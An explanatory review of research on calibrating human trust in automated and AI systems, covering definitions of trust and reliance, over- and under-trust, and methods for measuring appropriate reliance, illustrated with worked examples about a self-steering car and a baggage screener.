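# Calibrating trust in AI systems: matching users' confidence to actual reliability

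## What it means for trust in a system to be calibrated

A person's trust in an automated system is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. Users who trust a system too much miss mistakes they could have caught, and those who trust it too little forgo useful help. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began studying trust calibration in the 1980s for industrial control rooms. The research has since spread to aircraft, cars, medical decision aids and conversational assistants.

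A system's reliability is the share of cases of a stated kind in which it is right, so it depends on which cases are counted. Suppose a self-steering car steers correctly for 99% of kilometres in clear weather but only 70% in snow, where it drifts because its cameras cannot see the lane markings. If a tenth of its driver's kilometres are snowy, its reliability over the whole year is about 96%. A driver who correctly believes that average can still be badly wrong about how reliable the car will be on a snowy road.

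The idea of calibrated trust grew out of supervisory control, in which an operator watches over automatic controllers and steps in when something goes wrong. In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might regulate how people deal with machines much as it regulates how they deal with each other. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, credit Bonnie Muir's 1987 work with the standard that trust should correspond exactly to a system's capabilities and performance. Muir and Neville Moray later had operators run a simulated pasteurising plant, and found that trust in the automatic controls depended mainly on how competent the controls seemed. FORRT's atlas of replications, under *Trust in automation. Part II*, lists one attempt to repeat that experiment, in 2021, which failed because the data patterns were inconsistent with the original ones. The concept of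 calibration does not depend on the result, but much of what researchers believe about how trust rises and falls comes from similar simulations.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. Without vulnerability, the question of trust hardly arises, as when a driver tries out the steering at walking pace in an empty car park. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) adds that the user must see the bad outcome as possible. By that standard, a driver who believes the car cannot fail does not trust it, because she perceives no risk.

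Reliance is behaviour: following a system's advice or leaving a task to it, whatever the reason. Lee and See place trust in a chain that they take from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and plenty else gets in between it and the behaviour. Our driver may doubt the car in snow and switch the steering on anyway because she is exhausted. On a clear day she may trust it completely and still steer by hand, because she enjoys driving or because the junction comes up before she can engage the system. Self-confidence matters as well. In a study of a navigation aid that Lee and See review, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in a strange one. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles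 for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, accordingly treat trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour as separate things. (Some authors use "reliance" differently. Jacovi and colleagues keep the word for dependence on objects to which nobody attributes intentions, such as a stool.)

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 papers, call trust calibrated when a system's perceived trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. Actual trustworthiness is how well the system performs its task in the conditions of use, and perceived trustworthiness is the user's estimate of that. Most experiments reduce actual trustworthiness to reliability. This is convenient but omits factors such as the severity of failures, since a car that drifts gently and one that swerves into the oncoming lane may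 fail equally often. The user bases her estimate on whatever evidence she has encountered. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, give the example of someone who repeatedly sees a chatbot write excellent poetry and concludes that it is highly competent. That conclusion is fair for poetry, but the poems are little evidence of how well the chatbot does arithmetic.

### Over-trust and under-trust

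Lee and See draw calibration as a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Points above it represent over-trust, and points below it represent under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust". Jacovi and colleagues instead use "distrust" for a belief that the system may not act in one's interest. That belief can be correct, as when a driver distrusts her car's steering in snow.

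Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, introduced the usual names for the behaviour that goes with each error. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They also defined abuse as automating a function without due regard for how this affects people's performance. As an example of misuse, Lee and See report that the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and that the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they describe how some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined the controllers' benefits.

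Automation bias and algorithm aversion are opposite patterns of behaviour. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, defines automation bias as the tendency of users to rely too much on AI systems. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it more narrowly as deferring to a system's output even when contrary evidence is available. An example is a driver who sees the car leaving its lane but does not take the wheel. In algorithm aversion, people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than their own, and may give up on it after seeing it err. Lee and See report that people who initially expect perfect automation can stop using it once they find it imperfect. They also cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system whose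 performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good.

A person's trust often can't be inferred from whether they use a system. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the hazard is. If one kilometre in 1,000 is icy, and an ice warning catches every icy kilometre but also sounds on 1% of the others, it will sound about eleven times in 1,000 kilometres and be right once. A driver who expects ten warnings in eleven to be false has calibrated trust in the warning, but whether she should ignore it depends on how much worse a skid is than slowing down unnecessarily.

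Misuse isn't a clear sign of over-trust either. Operators with several other jobs to do miss failures in a highly reliable system, but operators who only monitor it catch nearly all of them. Over-trust could explain the misses. Moray proposed another explanation, which Lee and See also report, that checking only occasionally on a system that seldom fails may be the best use of limited attention, even though operators will miss some failures. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the operators believed about the system and how much checking it would have interfered with their other jobs.

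Trusting a system too little or too much can keep a user from discovering the mistake. A driver who never turns on automated steering doesn't see how it performs, so her opinion may not change when the software improves. A driver who trusts it highly watches it less and misses faults that might have lowered her trust.

### What trust rests on, and how finely it varies

Lee and See, following earlier work by Lee and Moray, distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can rest. *Performance* is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the user is using it as they intended. In the first autumn after our driver buys her car, its performance has been nearly faultless, all of it on clear roads, and gives her no reason to worry about December.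 Understanding its process (the cameras need to see lane markings) or its purpose (according to the manual, the system is for clear motorways) could warn her.

Lee and See conclude that trust develops according to the information people have, not in a fixed series of stages. Muir expected trust in a machine to grow from predictability through dependability to faith, but in her experiment with Moray, faith came first, after the operators had read a description of what the automation was for.

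They also distinguish calibration from resolution and specificity. Calibration describes whether the level of trust is too high, too low or about right. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. The car's reliability falls from 99% on clear roads to 70% in snow, so if the driver's estimate falls only from 97% to 94%, her resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. With high functional specificity, she trusts the lane-keeping and the emergency braking to different degrees, and with high temporal specificity, her trust changes as soon as the snow starts. A driver who believes the car is about 96% reliable on every road is well calibrated over the year, but she underestimates its reliability by 3 points in clear weather and overestimates it by 26 points in snow, where too much trust could kill her.

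Users can know about a weakness in a system and still trust the rest of it. According to Lee and See's review, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant one, and people keep relying on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. The first finding deserves only moderate confidence, because part of the evidence for it comes from the Muir and Moray experiment that later failed to replicate.

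The most specific level at which trust can be calibrated is the single case. Discrimination is the user's ability to tell, in each case, whether the system is right or wrong. Jacovi and colleagues show why it matters with a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than chance. Suppose an explanation reveals that the model is right more often about some kinds of case than others, as a credit-scoring model might be for certain groups of applicants. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but the user now has grounds to trust it in particular cases. On this view, what people call trust in a model's correctness is having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

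### Trust with the right cause

A driver's trust can also match her car's ability by luck. She might rate the steering highly because the dashboard is handsome, and the steering happens to be excellent. Jacovi and colleagues would call her trust unwarranted, because they consider trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. In their account, a system is trustworthy "to some contract" if it is capable of keeping that contract. A contract is any behaviour the user counts on, such as keeping the lane in clear weather, keeping it in snow, or sounding a warning before handing back control. This car is trustworthy to the first contract but not the second, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is trustworthy without saying for what.

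They propose testing the cause by intervention. A researcher measures the user's trust, changes how well the system performs (by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with a perfect one), and then measures trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. If engineers secretly made a car's steering worse and a driver who admired the dashboard trusted the car as much as before, her trust never had much to do with the steering. Lee and See's review describes trust as having inertia, declining gradually after a fault and recovering gradually, so a researcher who takes the second measurement too early could mistake slow trust for unwarranted trust.

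Jacovi and colleagues remark that other writers call warranted trust "calibrated", but their causal definition differs from requiring the level of trust to match the system's reliability, and trust can meet either standard without meeting the other. In the dashboard case, the driver's trust is at the right level but doesn't have the right cause. Another driver's estimate might rise and fall with the car's real performance, as the causal definition requires, but always sit ten points too high. The first driver is safe until a bad software update makes the car less reliable, while the second trusts the car too much all along.

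Appearances influence trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite a clinical study by Ghassemi and others in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing the doctors' accuracy. Lee and See cite work in which pilots more often followed an aid's advice blindly when the advice came with detailed pictures.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the system actually reasons and finds that this matches her idea of good reasoning. It is extrinsic when it comes from the system's observed behaviour, for example in tests, so it is only as good as those tests. A million kilometres of driving on dry roads would support trust in a self-driving car in clear weather, but would not test how it drives in snow.

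### The user's calibration and the model's

Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" to describe a property of the model. Many systems give each output a model confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the output is correct. The model is calibrated if these estimates match how often its outputs are correct, whether or not anyone looks at the estimates. For example, if the car's model is calibrated, the car steers correctly on 80% of the kilometres for which its display reads 80%.

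The driver still has to interpret the confidence display. She may take 80% to mean "fine" and look away, although something goes wrong on one such kilometre in five, or take it for a fault message and switch off steering that would have done better than she does. Even if she reads the display correctly, she will over-trust the car if the engineers tuned the display on clear roads and it still shows 95% in snow. A display fixed at 96% would be calibrated over the year, but she couldn't use it to judge how the weather affects the car's reliability. Jacovi and colleagues mention calibrated probabilities as one way to let users separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. For this to work, the probabilities have to differ between cases, and the user has to know what to do with them.

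### Cooperation and delegation

What calibrated trust requires of a user depends on the system's role, and Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish two roles, cooperation and delegation. In cooperation, the user accepts or rejects each output, as when a decision aid alerts a baggage screener to a dangerous object or suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. In delegation, the system acts largely on its own, as autonomous vehicles do. They reason that cooperation should require less trust because the user keeps more autonomy, but add that a user who becomes passive may turn cooperation into delegation. The self-steering car falls between the two, since it acts alone while its driver is supposed to supervise.

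The roles also differ in what a user can learn. A doctor who rejects a suggested diagnosis has seen it and may later find out whether it was right, but a driver who steers by hand gets no evidence of what the automatic steering would have done. Lee and See suggest that this lack of evidence is one reason trust does not fully recover when automation improves.

Calibrated trust does not guarantee a better result either. The US National Academies, in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), point to conflicting findings on whether it improves the joint performance of person and machine. They explain part of the conflict by noting that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly in the same situations. Heavy snow, for example, may block the view of both the driver and the cameras, and she can then know exactly how poor the car's steering is and still be unable to steer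 any better herself. The National Academies also allow that it can make sense to rely on a system that does a task worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important. On a clear motorway, the driver might steer slightly better than the car and still do well to leave the lane-keeping to it and watch the traffic.

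## How the gap between trust and reliability is measured

Suppose our driver averages 5.6 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire, and her car steers correctly on 96% of kilometres. We can't tell from these two numbers whether she trusts the car too much, because there is no rule for which questionnaire score corresponds to 96%. Wischnewski and colleagues attribute this problem to trust and capability being on different scales, which researchers can't compare directly. Definitions often obscure the problem. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, for example, describes calibrated trust as the difference between believed and actual trustworthiness, but subtracting one from the other requires both to be in the same unit.

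One way to measure the gap is to ask a driver how likely her car is to succeed at a task, as a percentage. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* defines trust as this estimate. If she answers 99% and the car succeeds 96% of the time, she over-trusts it by three points. The question has to specify the conditions, such as clear roads or snow. Her answer also shows only how trustworthy she thinks the car is, not whether she would take a risk by relying on it. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, try to put trust, reliance and capability on ratio scales, using a game that people play with a robot.

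Asking users whether their trust is about right works less well. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* uses this "self-assessed" calibration because the study did not measure how well the system performed. But a user who over-trusts a system believes it deserves her trust, so she would probably report that her trust is about right.

### What trust questionnaires measure

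The most widely used trust questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Sixteen of the 96 papers in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey used it. People rate twelve statements about a system, seven favourable (such as "the system is dependable") and five unfavourable. Jian and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the two sets of ratings and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Researchers who agree reverse the five unfavourable ratings and average all twelve.

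Later validation studies don't support the single scale. Spain and others tested the questionnaire on automation and found that trust and distrust formed two separate factors, each a group of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Scharowski and colleagues found the same for AI in an experiment in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy systems and rated them. Some of the split could come from the wording, since people may respond differently to unfavourable statements whatever the subject. The choice of scoring still matters, because a combined score can nearly erase the difference between two very different sets of answers. A driver who rates every statement 6, favourable or unfavourable, gets a combined score of 4.3, while a driver with no opinion, who answers 4 throughout, gets 4.0.

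The first driver's answers may make sense together. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) describe high trust combined with high distrust as pursuing opportunities while monitoring the risks. That is roughly what a driver supervising automated steering should do. They also cite the psychologist Vaske's complaint that most work on separate dimensions of trust repeats common-sense assumptions without testing them.

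Researchers alter the wording of validated scales in more than half of publications that use them, according to an estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite. For instance, they replace "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". The original validation doesn't automatically apply to the altered scale. Other researchers write a single question of their own, which is quick to answer in the middle of a task but makes results hard to compare across studies. Even a good questionnaire needs a suitable experiment. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers and found that many experiments did not fully include the elements of trust, such as vulnerability, and so may have measured something else.

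Questionnaire scores also predict behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was 0.43, so their reports accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less.

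### Three ways to compare trust with reliability

Most of the studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed avoid the scale problem by comparing a better system with a worse one. If people report more trust in the better system, the researchers count their trust as calibrated. Suppose users of a 90% reliable system give it an average trust score of 5.8, and users of a 60% reliable system give theirs 5.1. The scores are in the right order, but the second group may still trust their system far more than its reliability justifies. Wischnewski and colleagues advise researchers to avoid such relative measures because they can't detect over-trust or under-trust.

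Correlating trust with reliability uses more of the data. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) varied the reliability of the automation each participant used and measured "trust sensitivity", which is how much a user's trust changes as reliability changes. This is close to Lee and See's resolution. Merritt and colleagues warned that very sensitive users might overreact to changes and so make poor decisions about when to rely on the automation.

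Users' estimates of reliability can correlate perfectly with actual reliability and still be wrong. For example, three users might each try four systems that are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. The first estimates all four correctly. The second estimates 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and would probably abandon the system that is right 60% of the time. The third estimates 95%, 96%, 97% and 98%, and over-trusts the worst system by 35 points. The correlation between estimate and reliability is 1 for all three users. Measuring how much the estimates differ from system to system would reveal the third user's error, but it would rate the second user, who overreacts to differences in reliability, above the first, whose estimates are correct.

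A third group of studies defines how an ideal user would behave and measures how far participants depart from it. In an experiment by Jensen and others, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images. They could check the images themselves or leave them to an automated aid, and earned credit for both speed and accuracy. The experimenters used the aid's reliability to define how many images participants should ideally delegate. For example, delegating 18 images would count as over-trust and delegating only 10 as under-trust.

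Unlike the other two measures, this one has a zero point, so it can show that someone relies on the aid too much, but not why. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that participants may delegate more just to reduce their workload. The ideal also depends on how much credit the experimenters give for speed, and a participant may value her time differently. The method suits cooperation better than delegation, because the user of an autonomous vehicle accepts or rejects the whole system, and researchers can observe little beyond when she takes over.

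The number of images a participant delegates also doesn't show whether they delegated the right ones. Two people could each delegate 14 images, one choosing those that the aid handles well and the other choosing at random.

### Following good advice and resisting bad advice

Measuring discrimination requires looking at individual cases. The simplest behavioural measure is how often people's final answers agree with the system's advice, but this includes people who would have given the same answer anyway and so did not rely on the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore pairs this "agreement fraction" with a "switch fraction", how often people adopt the advice after first disagreeing with it.

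Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, go a step further and separate switches to correct advice from switches to wrong advice. The participant first answers alone, then sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. They set aside cases in which the advice merely confirms the first answer, because nobody can tell there whether the participant relied on the system or on herself. From the rest they calculate two ratios, whose formulas *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

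- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases in which the user was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she ended up with the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases in which the user was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept the right answer.

Suppose a baggage screener judges whether each of 100 bags contains a dangerous object. She gets 60 right on her own, and her automated aid gets 80 right. She keeps her answer when the aid agrees with her and sometimes switches when it disagrees.

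| Before she sees the advice | Bags | Her final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 48 | 48 |
| Only the aid is right | 32 | 24 |
| Only the screener is right | 12 | 3 |
| Both are wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

She switches in 24 of the 32 cases where the aid alone is right, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. She also switches in 9 of the 12 cases where she alone was right, so her relative self-reliance is 25%. She follows the aid in 75% of disagreements whether its advice is good or bad, and could have done equally well by following it at random three times in four. The aid has raised her score from 60 to 75, but she would have scored 80 by always following it.

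Her agreement fraction would be misleading because she and the aid had agreed from the start on 56 of the 89 bags where her final answer matches the aid's.

The sum of the two ratios also shows whether a user can tell good advice from bad. Someone who follows advice at a fixed rate, whether or not it is right, has a relative AI reliance equal to that rate and a relative self-reliance equal to one minus it, so the two add up to 100%, as 75% and 25% do here. A total above 100% means the user can tell the difference to some extent. Her second ratio is less certain than the first because it is based on only 12 bags. If she had resisted the aid on one more of them, the ratio would have risen by eight points.

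Reporting only one ratio can make a trade-off look like a success. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants accepted correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they were based on features. But participants who saw examples also resisted wrong advice less often than those who saw no explanation. Both effects are uncertain in size, with intervals from about one point or less to more than twenty.

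Adding up good decisions can also mislead because the total can rise even if users get no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts both following correct advice and overriding wrong advice as appropriate reliance, and explanations raised this score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But with explanations, participants followed wrong and correct advice more often by about the same amount, so there was no sign that they had become better at distinguishing the two. Following all advice more often can raise the score whenever the advice is right more often than wrong. If our screener began following the aid every time, she would handle 32 of the 44 disagreements correctly instead of 27, and her discrimination would still be zero.

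Researchers have not settled on one measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists studies that report the two components separately, add them, take their ratio or treat them as two dimensions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively and grouped them by three views of what the term means. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so there is little evidence on how experts would score. All of these measures need a correct answer for each case, which many real decisions lack.

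### Relying at the wrong rate, or in the wrong cases

The screener's results conflict on whether she should follow the aid more often. She does worse than the aid alone, which suggests that she relies on it too little. But she got nine bags wrong by accepting wrong advice and eight by rejecting right advice, which suggests that she relies on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that such contradictions arise because the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, does not separate following advice at the wrong overall rate from following it in the wrong cases.

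Their framework compares the user with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same case, her first answer and the system's advice, and knows how often each is right in cases of that kind. The rational decision-maker only chooses between the two answers. The comparison uses five quantities:

- The *reliance level*, γ, is the probability that the user goes with the system, given that it disagrees with her first answer.
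- The *baseline*, R₀, is the better of two scores: the one from always following the system and the one from always keeping the first answer.
- The *benchmark*, R, is the rational decision-maker's expected score.
- The *constrained benchmark*, Rᵐ, is the best score that a rational decision-maker could expect if she had to follow the system exactly as often as the user does.
- The *behavioural score*, B, is what the user actually achieves.

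The user's total shortfall is R − B. Guo and colleagues split it into *reliance loss*, R − Rᵐ, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss*, Rᵐ − B, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They divide both by R − R₀, the most anyone could gain by looking at individual cases, to make different experiments comparable.

How much of the screener's shortfall comes from each cause depends on what she could have learned from the bags. Suppose first that nothing about a bag indicates whether she or the aid is more likely to be right. Her best policy is then to follow the aid every time, which gives 80 right answers. (Schemmer and colleagues likewise argue that when errors are random and users can't detect a pattern in them, users should always follow whichever is better on average, themselves or the AI.) Under these conditions, anyone who follows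 the aid in 75% of disagreements can expect at most 75 right answers, and she gets 75. Her whole loss comes from relying on the aid too little.

Now suppose that the aid is less reliable on bags full of electronics. Eleven of the 44 disagreements concern such bags, and the aid is right in only 3 of them and the screener in 8. In the other 33, the aid is right in 29 and the screener in 4. A rational screener would trust herself on electronics and follow the aid otherwise, judging 48 + 29 + 8 = 85 bags correctly. She would follow the aid in 33 of the 44 disagreements, the same rate as our screener. Our screener judges ten fewer bags correctly because she follows the aid in the wrong cases.

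| What the bags reveal | R | Rᵐ | B | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who is right | 80 | 75 | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| Whether they hold electronics | 85 | 85 | 75 | 0 | 10 |
| Exactly who is right | 92 | 91 | 75 | 1 | 16 |

She behaves the same way in every row, but the remedy differs. In the first row, a supervisor should tell her to follow the aid more. In the second row, following the aid more would raise her score to 80 at most, while learning about electronics could raise it to 85.

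The framework also scores decisions by their payoffs rather than by the number of right answers. For example, it can penalize missing a weapon much more than opening a harmless bag. It gives little weight to a choice between two answers that are about equally likely to be right, because picking the less likely one lowers the average payoff only slightly.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and others, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed it somewhat too often, but that this barely lowered their performance. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. This suggests that lowering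 participants' general trust in the AI would have helped little.

In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering the participants' answers as well as the AI's. Such an experiment can show whether people defer to a better system, but it can show little about whether they know when not to defer.

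These results depend on how well researchers can estimate what a rational user would have known. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, they cannot count how often the AI is right in identical cases. For their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated their data as the whole truth, which in effect lets the rational decision-maker see the answers. The last row of the table shows this analysis, where discrimination loss is largest. Their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together, which gives a more cautious benchmark. We can therefore be more confident about which of the two losses is larger than about the exact difference. Discrimination loss can arise because the user misjudges the system or because she misjudges herself, and the framework does not separate these causes.

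Signal detection methods separate how well people distinguish two kinds of case from how readily they give one of the answers. Research using these methods also finds a large shortfall. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, people working with an automated aid did much worse than someone would by combining their own judgment with the aid's in the statistically ideal way. Their performance was closest to that of the two least efficient strategies the researchers modelled.

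Measuring reliance case by case can also change it. Both Schemmer's ratios and Guo's benchmark depend on what the user would have answered alone, so most experiments ask for that answer before showing the advice. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, by Fogliato and others, some participants saw the AI's recommendation only after predicting whether a defendant would be re-arrested, and others saw it from the start. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Experiments that require a first answer may therefore make users' reliance look better than it would be in a workplace where the advice appears immediately.

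### Whether miscalibrated trust can be useful

All of these measures treat a gap between trust and reliability as a fault, but *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* (Collins and Juvina, 2021) argues that temporary gaps can be essential to long-term success. Its clearest example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Once they are stuck in mutual betrayal, neither has evidence that the other is trustworthy, and they can escape only if one risks cooperating anyway.

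Collins and Juvina tested the idea with a different game. They recruited 44 people online and dropped 11 whose choices looked erratic. In each round, a participant received 40 points and could divide them between herself and three partners. Any points a partner accepted quadrupled, and the partner could return some of them. The partners were computer programs, although half the participants believed they were people. One partner was available in every round, another in about one round in three, and the last in about one in six. Each partner returned three points for every point sent in the first 70 rounds, but an average of only one in the last 50.

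During the first part, participants sent more and more to the partner who was always available and less to the other two, although all three were equally generous. Collins and Juvina interpret this as under-trust. After the returns fell, participants sharply cut what they sent to their favourite and temporarily sent more to the others. Collins and Juvina interpret this increase as over-trust, an attempt to build new relationships when an old one had failed.

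Both patterns have simpler explanations. Points sent to an absent partner came back without growing, so during the first part participants earned most by sending everything to the partner who was always there, even if they believed all three were equally trustworthy. A questionnaire did show less trust in the two partners who were often absent, but participants filled it in after the game, when none of the partners had been generous for 50 rounds. The later increase came within about three rounds, before many participants could have seen how the rarer partners now behaved. When they had last dealt with those partners, they had received three points for every point sent. Trying them again was a reasonable response to that evidence, and it lost them no points on average, because the partners still returned what they received.

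The experiment also could not show that over-trust is beneficial, because the programs never reciprocated these attempts to build trust. Collins and Juvina acknowledge this and base their argument that over-trust is useful on earlier work with other games. They also caution that the results may not hold for other levels of generosity or availability.

A narrower version of their claim is more convincing. It can be worth relying on a partner or a machine more than its record justifies, to find out whether it has improved. Users can do this while their trust stays perfectly calibrated. The driver may think that her car is only 70% reliable in snow and still test its automatic steering after a software update, on an empty road with her hands on the wheel. Between people there is another reason to take the risk, because being trusted may make someone more trustworthy. That reason mostly doesn't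 apply to a machine whose performance doesn't depend on whether its user trusts it.

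## What the survey of 96 papers found

Suppose a hospital adds explanations to a diagnostic aid, and its doctors then trust the aid more. This could be good or bad depending on how accurate the aid is, because some of the doctors may have trusted it too much already. Wischnewski and colleagues built their survey around this point. They searched Google Scholar, Scopus, the Association for Computing Machinery's library and several conference proceedings, finishing on 22 November 2022, and found over 1,000 papers, of which 96 met their criteria.

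To be included, a paper had to be peer-reviewed and report quantitative results from human participants. It also had to measure trust, define how capable the system was, and compare the two. A paper could meet this last requirement just by assuming that people should trust a highly reliable system more than an unreliable one. A study that only compared trust with and without an explanation did not qualify, because nobody can judge whether extra trust is appropriate without knowing what the system can do.

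Only two medical papers qualified, one on diagnosis and one on a triage robot. Many other medical studies had tried to raise trust regardless of the system's ability. Wischnewski and colleagues suspect this is because people generally under-trust automated systems in health care. Researchers on automated driving, by contrast, had often tried to reduce unwarranted trust in the car.

### The experiments behind the findings

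The 96 papers report 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. The laboratory studies had 72 participants on average, and the online studies had 232. At least 29 of the laboratory studies recruited students, while eight recruited experts. The tasks came from security and safety, transport, the military, production, gaming and medicine, with a seventh group for everything else, such as predicting incomes or classifying plants. In several studies, students did the work of professionals, such as screening baggage. Some experimenters trained participants first to make up for their inexperience, or paid them for good performance so that they had something to lose.

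Most papers give few details about the kind of system participants used. Five describe machine learning and eight mention artificial intelligence. In others, the system was fictitious or a hidden person did its work. Most experimenters set the system's reliability themselves, for example by giving different groups aids that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. This makes it easy to compare trust with reliability, but when an aid's errors are random, participants can't learn to tell when it is right and when it is wrong.

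### Four dimensions of calibration

Wischnewski and colleagues sort the methods for calibrating trust along four dimensions, starting with timing. They call a method "exo" if it works before or after use, and "endo" if it works during use. A manual that warns the driver about snow is an exo method. A dashboard light that comes on when the cameras lose sight of the lane markings is an endo method.

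| When | Methods in the survey |
|---|---|
| Before use | Information about the system's capabilities, reliability or known faults; a training phase; "cognitive forcing", which makes users think critically before they accept advice |
| During use | Alarms and warning signals; displays of confidence or uncertainty; explanations; giving commands or only reporting status; promises to do better |
| After use | Feedback on how well the system or the user performed; feedback on how the user's trust behaved |

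A method can also produce *warranted* or *unwarranted* trust. Telling the driver how often her car fails in snow and giving the car a friendly voice may both make her trust it more, but only the failure rate gives her a reason to adjust her trust.

Methods are either *static*, treating every user alike as the manual does, or *adaptive*, responding to signs that a particular user is relying on the system too much or too little, as Okamura and Yamada's prompts do. In another experiment with an adaptive method, by Chen and others, a robot clearing a table estimated how much its human partner trusted it and took this into account when choosing its next action, which improved the pair's performance. Most methods in the survey were static. Wischnewski and colleagues favour adaptive ones because they shift the burden of calibration from the user to the system.

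Finally, a method can inform users about *performance* or *process*, two of Lee and See's three grounds for trust. The car's failure rate in snow is information about performance. A statement about how its cameras work is information about process. The driver has to infer the car's reliability from that statement, which people with less technical knowledge may be unable to do.

None of the four dimensions records exactly what a display tells the user. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, sort this information into seven kinds, including similar past cases, the system's past performance and its estimate of its own uncertainty. They show that two well-known experiments that support showing "confidence" defined it differently. In one, it meant how often the system had been right in the past, and in the other, how closely the current case resembled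 the system's training data. As the snow begins, the driver's car could score 96% on the first measure and very low on the second. A finding that "confidence displays work" may therefore combine results about displays that would give her opposite advice.

### How well people calibrate without help

Many of the experiments had a control group that received no help. These groups usually placed more trust in the more reliable system, but in some studies they trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable systems too little.

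Limited experience could also produce these errors, even in people with good judgment. Suppose someone expects automated aids to be about 80% reliable, and gives this expectation as much weight as ten observed cases. After ten cases with each aid, she should estimate the reliability of a 60% reliable aid at 70% and that of a perfect aid at 90%. She over-trusts the first and under-trusts the second despite using her evidence sensibly, and both errors would shrink with more experience. Short experiments may therefore exaggerate how badly people would calibrate their trust in a system they use every day.

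Other findings are harder to explain by a lack of experience. In a study by Chen and others on cyber security, false alarms lowered perceived trustworthiness more than missed threats did. In an experiment by Walliser and others, after one system proved inaccurate, people reported less trust in similar but independent systems and checked them more often. Lee and See would call this low functional specificity.

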